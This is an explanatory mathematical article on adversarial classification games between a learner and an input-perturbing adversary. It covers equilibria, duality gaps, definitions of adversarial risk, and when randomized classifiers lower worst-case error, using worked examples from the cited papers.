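# Nash equilibria in adversarial classification games, and what randomized classifiers gain

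## What game do the learner and the adversary play?

An adversarial classification game is a mathematical model of a contest between two players. The learner chooses a rule that sorts inputs into classes, and the adversary alters the inputs slightly to make the rule misclassify them. Researchers in machine learning use the game to work out how many errors an attack can force and what kind of rule minimizes them. Much of their work concerns equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own, and randomized classifiers, which decide partly by chance.

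### Classification and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $h$ that assigns one label from a finite set to each input $x$. For example, the input might be a photograph, stored as a list of pixel values, and the labels might be "cat" and "dog". We model the data as pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its true label, drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The 0-1 loss on a pair is 1 when $h(x)\neq y$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier's risk is its average loss over the distribution, which equals its probability of error.

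A low risk on ordinary data gives little protection against deliberate changes to the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines an adversarial example as a perturbed input $x+\eta$ that the classifier labels differently from $x$, which it had labelled correctly. The perturbation $\eta$ can be too small for a person to notice. In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.00 under an attack that could shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

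Those 8 steps (0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) are a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest distance the adversary may move any input. That distance can be measured in different norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm measures straight-line distance. Pinot and colleagues pair a budget of 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$ with 0.8 in $\ell_2$ because the two sets of permitted perturbations have equal volume in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image.

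The adversary knows the true label of each input and can use it to choose the perturbation, but cannot change the label. For example, a perturbed image of a cat still has the true label "cat". *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) enforces this rule through the cost of an attack.

The adversarial risk of a classifier is its expected error when every input suffers the worst perturbation within the budget:

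$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The supremum is 1 if any point within ε of $x$ gets the wrong label. An input the classifier already gets wrong also counts as an error, since the adversary can leave it unchanged. So the adversarial risk is never below the ordinary risk, and the two are equal at ε = 0. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) still starts from an adversary who picks, for each input, the loss-maximizing point within ε.

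*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. Inputs lie on a line. The point 0 has probability 1/2 and a negative label, while −1 and +1 each have probability 1/4 and a positive label. The adversary's budget is 1. One classifier, $f_1$, labels points to the left of −1/2 positive and all others negative. Its mirror image, $f_2$, labels only points to the right of 1/2 positive.

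Without an adversary, $f_1$ errs only on the inputs at +1, so its risk is 1/4. The adversary makes it err on every input by moving the negative inputs from 0 to −1 and the positive inputs from −1 to 0, since $f_1$ already misclassifies the inputs at +1. The adversarial risk of $f_1$ is therefore 1, and by symmetry $f_2$ has the same adversarial risk.

### The two orders of play

A strategy for the adversary is a function $\varphi$ that sends each labelled input to a point within ε of it. If the learner plays $h$ and the adversary plays $\varphi$, the payoff $R(h,\varphi)$ is the probability that $h$ misclassifies the perturbed input. The learner tries to minimize this payoff and the adversary tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum.

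The outcome can depend on who commits first. If the learner does, the result is

$$\inf_h\,\sup_\varphi\, R(h,\varphi),$$

where inf and sup stand for the minimum and maximum, except that no strategy need actually reach them. For a fixed $h$ the adversary does best by attacking each input separately, so (leaving technical questions of measurability aside) the inner supremum is just $R_\varepsilon(h)$. The whole expression is the lowest adversarial risk available to the learner. This order suits a system already in use, which an attacker can study at leisure.

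If the adversary commits first, the result is $\sup_\varphi\inf_h R(h,\varphi)$. The attack must then do damage whichever classifier the learner picks. Pinot and colleagues relate this order to transferable attacks, which succeed against many different classifiers.

Moving second is never a disadvantage. This fact, weak duality, takes two lines to prove. For any particular $h_0$ and $\varphi_0$,

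$$\inf_h R(h,\varphi_0)\;\le\; R(h_0,\varphi_0)\;\le\;\sup_\varphi R(h_0,\varphi).$$

The left end does not involve $h_0$ and the right end does not involve $\varphi_0$, so one may take the supremum of the left over $\varphi_0$ and the infimum of the right over $h_0$, which gives

$$\sup_\varphi\inf_h R(h,\varphi)\;\le\;\inf_h\sup_\varphi R(h,\varphi).$$

The duality gap is the difference between the two sides of the minimax inequality. When the gap is zero, both sides equal the value of the game, and neither player loses anything by going first.

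The example on the line has a gap if the learner may use only $f_1$ and $f_2$. The adversary can always send the positive inputs to 0, where both classifiers output "negative", so its only real decision is where to send the negative inputs. The table gives the probability of error.

| | Negative inputs go to −1 | Negative inputs go to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays $f_1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Learner plays $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |

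If the learner commits first, its risk is 1, because the adversary picks the column that is worse for the learner. If the adversary commits first, the learner's risk is only 1/2, so the duality gap is 1/2.

### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game this means a saddle point of the payoff: a pair $(h^*,\varphi^*)$ with

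$$R(h^*,\varphi)\;\le\;R(h^*,\varphi^*)\;\le\;R(h,\varphi^*)\quad\text{for all } h \text{ and } \varphi.$$

If $(h^*,\varphi^*)$ is a saddle point, the duality gap is zero. The learner can play $h^*$ to keep the risk at or below $R(h^*,\varphi^*)$, and the adversary can play $\varphi^*$ to keep it at or above that value. The inf-sup is therefore at most the sup-inf, and weak duality gives the opposite inequality.

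The converse also requires each player to have a strategy that reaches the optimum, which a gap of zero does not guarantee. For example, a player who must name a positive number and pay that amount can get as close to zero as they like, but no positive number is the best one to name. A weaker notion, the δ-approximate equilibrium, handles such cases by requiring only that neither player can gain more than δ by switching strategies. Meunier and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, in which the adversary's strategy is exactly optimal and the learner's is within δ of optimal.

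So far each player has made one definite choice, called a pure strategy. No pair of pure strategies in the table above is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player would rather switch. The same is true of matching pennies, the simplest game of this kind. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins Odd's coin if the coins match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. Each entry is Even's gain and Odd's loss.

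| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even plays tails | −1 | +1 |

If both players show heads, Odd prefers to switch to tails. Even then prefers tails too, which makes Odd prefer heads. One player always wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

A mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies, stops the cycle. Suppose Odd plays heads with probability $q$. Even then expects $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails. If these differ, Even will favour one side, and Odd could exploit that. They are equal only at $q=1/2$. By the same calculation for Odd, Even must also play heads with probability $1/2$, so this is the only equilibrium, and its value is 0.

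In the example on the line, if the learner draws $f_1$ or $f_2$ with probability 1/2 each, its risk is the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4, whichever column the adversary picks. If the adversary sends the negative inputs left or right with equal probability, the risk is also 3/4 for either classifier. Neither player gains by changing strategy, so these strategies form a mixed equilibrium. Randomizing lowers the learner's worst-case risk from 1 to 3/4.

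### Randomized classifiers

A randomized classifier assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and samples its answer from that distribution. One common kind, the mixture or randomized ensemble, consists of deterministic classifiers $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$. For each input, the system draws a new classifier according to these weights, so the probability of the label $y$ at $x$ is the total weight of the classifiers that give $x$ that label. Pinot and colleagues point out that each classifier keeps an influence in proportion to its weight, unlike in a vote, where the majority always determines the answer.

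What the adversary knows matters a good deal here. It knows the classifiers and their weights, but has to choose its perturbation before the draw. For a distribution μ over classifiers, the adversarial risk is therefore

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(h(x')\neq y\big)\Big],$$

with the supremum outside the probability over $h$. An adversary who saw the draw could tailor its attack to the classifier in use. The risk would then be the average of $R_\varepsilon(h)$ over μ, and an average is never below the smallest of the numbers that go into it. Randomizing could not help. On the line, such an adversary would push the risk of the half-and-half mixture back up to 1.

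In theoretical computer science, an "oblivious adversary" knows the algorithm but not its coin tosses. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) describes randomization as useful against such an adversary when several functions are equally good in the worst case and no single input is bad for all of them. The two classifiers on the line meet this condition for the negative inputs, because neither destination fools both. Without an adversary, the best deterministic classifiers do just as well as a mixture, because the mixture's ordinary risk is an average of the ordinary risks of its classifiers.

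### Why Nash's theorem does not settle the matter

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. A game is finite if it has finitely many players and each has finitely many pure strategies. A mixed strategy in such a game is a list of probabilities, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1. The players' possible mixed strategies together form a closed, bounded, convex set, and expected payoffs vary continuously over it. Nash defined a continuous map from this set to itself whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map has at least one fixed point.

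Some models of adversarial classification are finite games, so Nash's theorem guarantees that they have a mixed equilibrium. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) studies one such game between an attacker and a defender, in which the defender's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium.

In the game with a perturbation budget, both players have infinitely many strategies. The adversary can move even a single input on a line to any of a continuum of points within ε of it, and a learner free to choose any decision boundary has infinitely many classifiers. Extensions of Nash's theorem to infinite games usually require continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets (roughly, sets in which every sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set).

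The 0-1 loss is not continuous. If a classifier answers "positive" at and above a threshold $t$, its loss on a negative input at $x$ is 0 while $t$ is above $x$, however close the two are. The loss jumps to 1 when $t$ reaches $x$. A sequence of strategies can therefore converge to a limit without their payoffs converging to the payoff at that limit. Pinot and colleagues note that neither Nash's theorem nor Sion's minimax theorem, which does cover infinite strategy sets, applies to their game. An equilibrium may still exist, but showing this requires a proof for the specific game.

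### Three theorems that seem to disagree

Later proofs, all for an adversary who moves each input by at most ε, appear to conflict. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no pure equilibrium, while Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that it has one. Meunier and colleagues prove that it has δ-approximate equilibria in mixed strategies for every δ above zero.

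These results do not contradict one another, because the games have different rules. Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from the adversary's payoff when it moves inputs, and they acknowledge that an equilibrium, which they consider trivial, can appear without the penalty. Pydi and Jog impose only the perturbation budget. They prove their result for two classes and leave it unclear how far it extends, whereas the theorem of Meunier and colleagues holds for any finite number of classes.

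The remaining condition is which classifiers the learner may use, and changing it changes the equilibrium in the example on the line. With only $f_1$ and $f_2$ available, the equilibrium is mixed and the risk is 3/4. If the learner may use any classifier, it can choose the one that answers "negative" everywhere. Perturbations don't affect that classifier, and it errs only on the positive inputs, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. The adversary can keep the risk from falling below 1/2 by moving every input to 0, where positive and negative are equally likely and any answer is wrong half the time. These two choices are best responses to each other, so the larger game has a pure equilibrium, and its deterministic classifier has a lower risk than the mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$.

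## What exactly may the adversary do, and does the definition matter?

The adversary's strategy φ sends each labelled input to a single point, while the adversarial risk takes the worst loss within ε of each input. Other definitions let the adversary move inputs at random or replace the whole data distribution. Pydi and Jog worked out when these definitions give a classifier the same risk. The definitions almost always agree for a fixed classifier, but an adversary who has to move first can do more damage under some than under others.

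### Four adversaries

Pydi and Jog compare four adversaries.

- The worst-point adversary causes the largest loss within ε of each input, as in the definition of $R_\varepsilon(h)$.
- The map adversary picks a function $f_y$ for each label, with $d(x,f_y(x))\le\varepsilon$. The function must be measurable, which means regular enough for probabilities to stay well defined. Identical inputs with the same label always end up at the same point.
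- The kernel adversary can move inputs at random. It has a probability distribution over nearby points for each labelled input (together these form a Markov kernel) and draws the destination from it.
- The distribution adversary replaces $p_y$, the distribution of inputs with label $y$, by any distribution $p'_y$ in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around $p_y$.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures how far mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. A coupling of $p$ and $p'$ is a joint distribution of pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ has distribution $p$ and $x'$ has distribution $p'$. It amounts to a plan for moving probability mass. If $\Pi(p,p')$ is the set of all couplings, the distance is

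$$W_\infty(p,p')=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(p,p')}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\ d(x,x'),$$

where ess sup is the largest distance in the plan, ignoring pairs with total probability zero. Some coupling always attains the infimum, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes. The ball of radius ε therefore contains exactly the distributions that one can produce by moving points by at most ε, which is also how *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes it informally.

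A limit on the average distance would be much looser. Suppose all the mass lies at 0 and the adversary moves 1% of it to 10. The average distance is 0.1, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 10. Meunier and colleagues enforce the strict limit with a cost function that is zero for moves within ε that keep the label and infinite for all others. The distributions with finite cost form a convex, compact set, which matters for the existence of mixed equilibria.

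A map is a kernel that puts probability 1 on a single destination. A kernel, in turn, produces a coupling that moves nothing farther than ε. The distribution adversary can therefore copy any kernel, and the kernel adversary can copy any map:

$$R_{\text{map}}(h)\;\le\;R_{\text{kernel}}(h)\;\le\;R_{W_\infty}(h).$$

The kernel and distribution adversaries are the same on the spaces that Pydi and Jog study, which include Euclidean space. Any coupling on these spaces splits into a distribution for $x$ and a conditional distribution for $x'$ given $x$, and the conditional distribution is a kernel.

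Because the label stays with the original input, even the best classifier for unperturbed data can have positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog note that zero risk is possible only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart. Some papers instead compare the classifier's prediction at $x'$ with the true label of $x'$, and under their definitions zero risk does not require this separation.

### When the risk is not well defined

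To compute an adversarial risk, one needs the probability that an input lies within reach of an error. With two classes, let $A$ be the set of points that $h$ labels positive and $A^c$ the set of all other points. A negative input is vulnerable if some point of $A$ lies within ε of it. These vulnerable points form the ε-expansion $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, which is the union of the closed balls of radius ε around the points of $A$. The adversarial risk is then

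$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\Pr(y=-1)\,p_{-1}\big(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big)+\Pr(y=+1)\,p_{+1}\big((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big).$$

A probability distribution assigns probabilities only to certain sets, usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets using complements and countable unions. The ε-expansion of $A$ is a union of possibly uncountably many balls, and it need not be Borel even if $A$ is.

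Pydi and Jog give a counterexample in three dimensions, a Borel set whose ε-expansion is not Borel. They start with a Borel set $S$ in the square $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ whose projection onto the first axis is not Borel. Such sets are known to exist. They then bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius ε around that axis, sending $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1,x_2,\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-x_2^2})$. The squared distance from this point to a point $(t,0,0)$ on the axis is $(t-x_1)^2+\varepsilon^2$, which is at most $\varepsilon^2$ only if $t=x_1$. The expansion of the bent set therefore meets the axis exactly in the projection of $S$. If the expansion were Borel, the projection would be too.

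Nobody is likely to train a classifier with such a decision region, but a theorem about all Borel classifiers has to allow for it. One fix is to assign probabilities to more sets. The ε-expansion of a Borel set is always analytic, meaning it is a continuous image of a Borel set. Under any probability distribution, an analytic set lies between two Borel sets of equal probability, so it can be given that probability too. The sets for which this works under every distribution make up the universal completion of the Borel sets. In *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) use this fix for any finite number of classes and prove that, among classifiers that may output probabilities, a Borel one attains the lowest adversarial risk.

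In Euclidean space one can also work with Lebesgue sets, the sets with a well-defined volume. Pydi and Jog show that the points at distance exactly ε from $A$ have total volume zero, so the ε-expansion of a Lebesgue set is also a Lebesgue set. They state the resulting theorem for all distributions, but it is guaranteed to hold only for data with a density. Suppose the negative inputs are spread evenly along a segment in the plane, and $A$ is a subset of a parallel segment exactly ε away. Any such $A$ has area zero, so it is a Lebesgue set. A negative input is vulnerable exactly when the point opposite it belongs to $A$, so if $A$ has no well-defined length, the vulnerable inputs have no well-defined probability.

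A simpler fix uses the closed expansion, the set of points whose distance to $A$ is at most ε. This set is closed and therefore Borel, but it can include inputs that the adversary cannot push into $A$. For example, the ε-expansion of the open interval $(0,1)$ is $(-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$, while its closed expansion is $[-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$. The distance from −ε to the interval is ε, but no point of the interval lies within ε of −ε. For data with a density, such boundary points have probability zero, so both expansions give the same risk.

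The problem disappears if the adversary must move inputs by strictly less than ε, since a union of open balls is open, but this can change the lowest possible risk. Suppose negative inputs lie at 0 and positive inputs at 2, each with probability 1/2, and ε = 1. If moves of exactly 1 are allowed, the adversary can send every input to 1, where any classifier is wrong half the time. If moves must be shorter than 1, the two classes never meet, and a classifier with its threshold at 1 makes no errors. Open and closed balls give different lowest risks for at most countably many values of ε, because the lowest risk with closed balls never falls as ε grows and the two can differ only where it jumps.

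### Randomness does not help against a fixed classifier

If the classifier is fixed, the expected loss from moving an input at random is an average of the losses at its possible destinations, so it cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball.

Pydi and Jog prove this for two classes. Let $p$ be the distribution of the negative inputs and $p'$ any distribution in its ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε. Some coupling of $p$ and $p'$ moves no mass farther than ε, so all the mass that ends up in $A$ started in its ε-expansion $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, and therefore $p'(A)\le p(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})$. To reach the bound, the adversary sends each input in $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ to a point of $A$ within ε and leaves the others where they are. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that these choices can form a measurable map. The same argument with $A^c$ covers the positive inputs.

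The table gives their conditions for the risks to be equal. The first three rows use the universal completion. Where the map and distribution risks are equal, the kernel risk equals them too, because it lies between them.

| Loss and classifier | Risks that are equal |
|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, two classes, Borel decision region | All four |
| Any loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input | All four |
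| Any loss that is upper semi-analytic in the input (a weaker condition) | Worst-point and distribution |
| 0-1 loss, two classes, Lebesgue decision region, data with densities | All four, and the closed-expansion risk |

A loss is upper semicontinuous if, whenever inputs converge to $x$, the loss at $x$ is at least as large as the limit of their losses. Under this condition, a single map can attain the worst case. Meunier and colleagues satisfy it for the two-class 0-1 loss by counting any point on the decision boundary as an error, whatever its label.

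Their result also covers randomized classifiers. Against any fixed mixture of classifiers, the adversary has a best response that sends each labelled input to a single point. A random attack is equally good only if, with probability 1, it picks points with the largest expected loss.

### Splitting mass when the adversary moves first

Meunier and colleagues argue that an adversary who moves first should randomize. The advantage is easy to calculate in a small example.

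Let the inputs lie on a line, with ε = 1. The negative inputs are all at 0, with total probability 1/2. The positive inputs are at −1.5 and 1.5, with probability 1/4 each. The learner may use any classifier. Once the adversary has moved, the learner does best to choose the more probable label at each point. Its error is therefore the sum, over all points, of the smaller of the two labels' probabilities.

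A map must send all the negative inputs to one point $t$ between −1 and 1. It can send the positive inputs at −1.5 only to points from −2.5 to −0.5, and those at 1.5 only to points from 0.5 to 2.5. These intervals do not overlap, so at most one group of positive inputs can join the negative inputs at $t$. If one does, the learner answers "negative" at $t$ and errs with probability 1/4, which is the largest error any map can force. The adversary can force it by moving both the negative inputs and the positive inputs at −1.5 to the point −1.

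If the adversary can move inputs at random, it sends half of the negative mass from 0 to −1 and the other half to 1. It also moves the positive inputs from −1.5 to −1 and from 1.5 to 1. The longest move has length 1, so all are within the budget. Each of the two points now holds probability 1/4 of each label, so any classifier errs with probability 1/4 at each point and 1/2 in total.

The learner can guarantee an error of 1/2 by answering "negative" everywhere, and it cannot do better even against maps. If a classifier answers "positive" at −1 or at 1, the adversary sends all the negative inputs there and causes an error of at least 1/2. If it answers "negative" at both points, the adversary sends the positive inputs to −1 and 1, again causing an error of at least 1/2.

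| | Adversary moves first | Learner moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary uses maps | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Adversary uses kernels or distributions | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With maps the duality gap is 1/4, so the game has no pure equilibrium. With kernels or distributions the gap is zero.

The gap arises because a map cannot split the mass at 0. If the negative inputs were spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, a map could send the left half to −0.8 and the right half to 0.8. The positive inputs can reach these points too, so the map would force an error of 1/2.

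The same is true much more generally. García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, consider distributions on a bounded region with straight-line distance. If the original distribution has a density bounded above and below by positive constants, a map can turn it into any other distribution on the region without moving any mass farther than the ∞-Wasserstein distance between them. When both classes have such densities, maps can therefore produce every distribution in the ball, so the adversary gains nothing by splitting mass.

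Brizzi, De Pascale and Kausamo (2021), in *L^∞-optimal transport for a class of strictly quasiconvex cost functions*, credit this kind of result to Champion, De Pascale and Juutinen. Jylhä extended it to other distances for which any point strictly between two displacements is shorter than the longer one. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, common in attacks on images, does not satisfy this condition, because (1, 1/2) lies between (1, 0) and (1, 1) but all three displacements have length 1. So Jylhä's theorem does not apply to this norm, although another method might.

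Assuming a density is also restrictive in practice. The distribution of a finite training set has no density, because it consists entirely of point masses like the one at 0.

### What "pure strategy" means for the adversary

Pinot and colleagues define a pure strategy for the adversary as a pair of maps, one for each label. Pydi and Jog define it as a pair of distributions, one from the ∞-Wasserstein ball around each class. Meunier and colleagues let the adversary choose from essentially the same distributions, but call the adversary randomized and the resulting equilibria mixed.

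In the example with positive inputs at −1.5 and 1.5, the adversary's split of the mass at 0 and the classifier's answer of "negative" everywhere are best responses to each other, so they form a pure equilibrium under Pydi and Jog's definition. Under Pinot and colleagues' definition of a strategy, the adversary could achieve the same split only by tossing a coin between two maps, which is a mixed strategy. A pure equilibrium in Pydi and Jog's sense therefore has a deterministic classifier, but its adversary may still move inputs at random.

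## Why does no pure equilibrium exist when perturbing has a cost?

Pinot and colleagues penalize the adversary for moving inputs. They prove that this game has no pure equilibrium, and that for every deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better in the worst case. Both results depend on the penalty, and the advantage of randomizing shrinks as the penalty shrinks.

### The penalized game

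There are two labels, −1 and +1. The learner chooses a classifier of the form $h(x)=\operatorname{sgn} g(x)$, where $g$ is a continuous function. On the boundary, where $g(x)=0$, the classifier outputs 0, which counts as an error for either label. The adversary chooses a pair of maps $\varphi=(\varphi_{-1},\varphi_{+1})$ and may move each input by at most ε < 1 in straight-line distance. The payoff is

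$$R(h,\varphi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where Ω is the penalty and λ its weight. Pinot and colleagues consider two penalties:

$$\Omega_{\text{mass}}(\varphi)=\Pr\big(\varphi_y(x)\neq x\big),\qquad \Omega_{\text{norm}}(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\varphi_y(x)\|_2 .$$

The mass penalty adds the same amount for every input the attacker moves, however short the move. It models an attacker who can send only a limited number of queries to the classifier. The norm penalty increases with the distance moved, as in a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for small perturbations.

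This adversary faces both a penalty and a perturbation budget, although Pydi and Jog describe the penalty as a replacement for the budget. The game is still zero-sum, so the adversary's penalty counts in the learner's favour. The payoff is therefore no longer just an error rate, and it is clearer to call it a score, which the learner tries to minimise.

### The equilibrium that the penalty removes

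Without a penalty, the adversary loses nothing by moving an input when the classifier already gets it wrong or when no move can cause an error. Pinot and colleagues find this unrealistic. Against a self-driving car, such an adversary could alter every image the camera might receive on any trip. The adversary's indifference can also produce an equilibrium that they call trivial, as they illustrate with two Gaussian distributions.

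As a numerical example, suppose that positive and negative inputs are equally likely and follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. Let ε = 0.5. The learner classifies inputs above 0 as positive and inputs below 0 as negative, which gives an error of 15.9% on unperturbed inputs. The adversary moves every positive input left by 0.5 and every negative input right by 0.5.

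The two bell curves now have means 0.5 and −0.5. The learner's error has risen to 30.9%, but the best threshold is still 0, so the learner has no reason to change it. The adversary has no reason to change its strategy either, because it has turned every input within its reach into an error. The two strategies therefore form a pure equilibrium.

With a mass penalty of any size, this attack is wasteful because it moves every input and so incurs a penalty of λ. The adversary could cause the same errors by moving only the positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 and the negative inputs between −0.5 and 0. These make up 15.0% of the data, so the penalty would be only 0.15λ.

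### The proof

The proof takes an arbitrary classifier $h$, finds the adversary's best response to it, and shows that $h$ is not a best response to that attack.

**Step 1. The adversary moves only inputs near the boundary.** If $h$ already mislabels a positive input $x$, the adversary gets 1 by leaving $x$ in place and less by moving it. If $h$ labels $x$ correctly and makes no error within ε of it, the adversary gets 0 by leaving $x$ in place and a negative amount by moving it. The adversary therefore leaves $x$ in place in both cases.

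The remaining positive inputs are those that $h$ labels correctly but that lie within ε of an error. Under the mass penalty, moving such an input across the boundary yields 1 − λ, which is positive, and any destination on the other side is equally good. Under the norm penalty, the adversary prefers the shortest move, so it pushes the input to the nearest point of the boundary, which already counts as an error. This yields 1 − λd, where d is the distance moved, and is also positive because d is at most ε, and λ and ε are both below 1. The same holds for negative inputs with the sides reversed.

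**In step 2, the learner chooses the more probable label.** This is still optimal because the learner cannot change the penalty once the adversary has fixed its attack. In any region that a best response labels positive, positive inputs must therefore be at least as probable as negative ones.

**Step 3** shows that the two conditions conflict. The adversary can reach the other side of the boundary from a zone on the positive side. By step 1, the attack moves all positive inputs out of this zone. It leaves the zone's original negative inputs in place, since $h$ already misclassifies them. Pinot and colleagues assume that both labels can occur throughout the input space, so the zone has some negative inputs. After the attack, the zone therefore contains only negative inputs, yet $h$ labels them positive, which contradicts step 2.

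In the Gaussian example, the learner's best response to the lower-cost attack is to swap its labels near 0, predicting "negative" between 0 and 0.5 and "positive" between −0.5 and 0. Its error against that attack falls from 30.9% to 6.7%, well below the 15.9% it had without any attack, because the adversary's moves have separated the labels near the boundary.

The old attack works poorly against the swapped classifier because it moves positive inputs from a zone where that classifier would get them wrong to one where it gets them right, and incurs a penalty for the move. An adversary who knows about the swap leaves those inputs alone and attacks others instead. Under this new attack, the swapped classifier's error rate is at least 40% for any λ and approaches 50% as λ approaches 0, so the learner has reason to switch again.

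The theorem holds only if some inputs lie within reach of the boundary, which the proof takes for granted. Suppose inputs of both labels are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and 90% of them are negative. A classifier that labels every input negative has no boundary, so an adversary who is penalized for moving inputs leaves them all in place. This classifier is also optimal on unperturbed data, so the two strategies form a pure equilibrium with an error of 10% for every λ between 0 and 1. The theorem holds whenever every classifier that is optimal on unperturbed data leaves some inputs open to attack, as in the Gaussian example.

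### Does the order of play matter?

Pinot and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the duality gap is always strictly positive, so the adversary does worse when it moves first. They read this as "no free lunch for transferable attacks", meaning that an attack designed to work against any classifier must be less effective than one tailored to a specific classifier.

The absence of an equilibrium doesn't by itself imply a strict gap, because a game with zero gap can also lack an equilibrium. Some of Pydi and Jog's theorems, for example, establish a zero gap without guaranteeing that an optimal classifier exists. Proving a strict gap also requires showing that both players can reach their optimum.

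Any gap in the Gaussian example is also small when λ is small. If the adversary commits to moving every input by 0.5, every classifier errs on at least 30.9% of inputs, so the score is at least 0.309 − λ. If the learner commits to the threshold at 0, the adversary's best score is 0.309 − 0.15λ. The gap is therefore at most 0.85λ, which is less than one percentage point for λ = 0.01. The equilibrium that the penalty removed is still an approximate equilibrium, because the learner gains nothing by switching and the adversary gains only 0.85λ.

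The attack that moves every point is as transferable as an attack can be, and it causes as many errors against the threshold at 0 as the tailored attack does. It is worse only because its perturbation cost is higher.

Pinot and colleagues also draw a conclusion about adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against it. They argue that the method can be fully effective only if the attack used in training remains optimal against the finished classifier. Their theorem implies that it never does, so they conclude that "no deterministic defense may be proof against every attack".

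The best attack changes after training, so testing a classifier only against the attack it trained on can be misleading. But this doesn't show that deterministic classifiers have a worse guarantee than randomized ones, because a classifier can have the lowest possible worst-case error without being part of an equilibrium. The case for randomizing requires a direct comparison, which their second theorem provides.

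### Mixing a classifier with the answer to its attack

Start with any deterministic classifier $h_1$. Let φ be the adversary's best response to $h_1$, and $h_2$ the learner's best response to φ. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability α and $h_2$ with probability 1 − α. Pinot and colleagues prove that, under the mass penalty, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case score than $h_1$ whenever

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

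Mixing two classifiers is meant to help because an attack designed for one tends to fail against the other. The paper illustrates this with a drawing in which attacks on the original classifier succeed at 8 points. Moving the boundary by adversarial training prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, which leaves 7. With an equal mixture, 2 of the old attacks always succeed, while the other 6 and 3 new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. The mixture does better here, but the drawing compares it with only two deterministic classifiers.

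Let $U$ be the zone on the positive side of $h_1$ from which the adversary can reach the negative side. The proof uses a simplified $h_2$ that differs from $h_1$ only in $U$, where it predicts negative. In the Gaussian example, $U$ runs from 0 to 0.5, so the threshold is 0 for $h_1$ and 0.5 for $h_2$. The table shows how much the adversary can get from one input in each of the four groups that matter, after subtracting the cost of any move.

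| Inputs | Against $h_1$ | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, in $U$ | $1-\lambda$ | $\max(1-\alpha,\,1-\lambda)$ |
| Negative, in $U$ | $1$ | $\max(\alpha,\,1-\lambda)$ |
| Positive, beyond $U$ but within ε of it | $0$ | $\max(0,\,1-\alpha-\lambda)$ |
| Negative, across the boundary but within ε of $U$ | $1-\lambda$ | $\max(0,\,\alpha-\lambda)$ |

The condition α > λ is needed for the first row. Because $h_2$ misclassifies positive inputs in $U$, the adversary can now gain 1 − α by leaving them in place. Moving them across the boundary, where both classifiers output "negative", still yields 1 − λ. This is the larger payoff when α > λ, so the adversary gets no more from these inputs than it did before.

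The requirement α > 1 − λ deals with the positive inputs in the third row. They were safe under $h_1$, but the adversary can now push them into $U$ and fool $h_2$. This attack succeeds with probability 1 − α and has a cost of λ. When α exceeds 1 − λ, the cost is higher than the expected reward, so the adversary doesn't attack.

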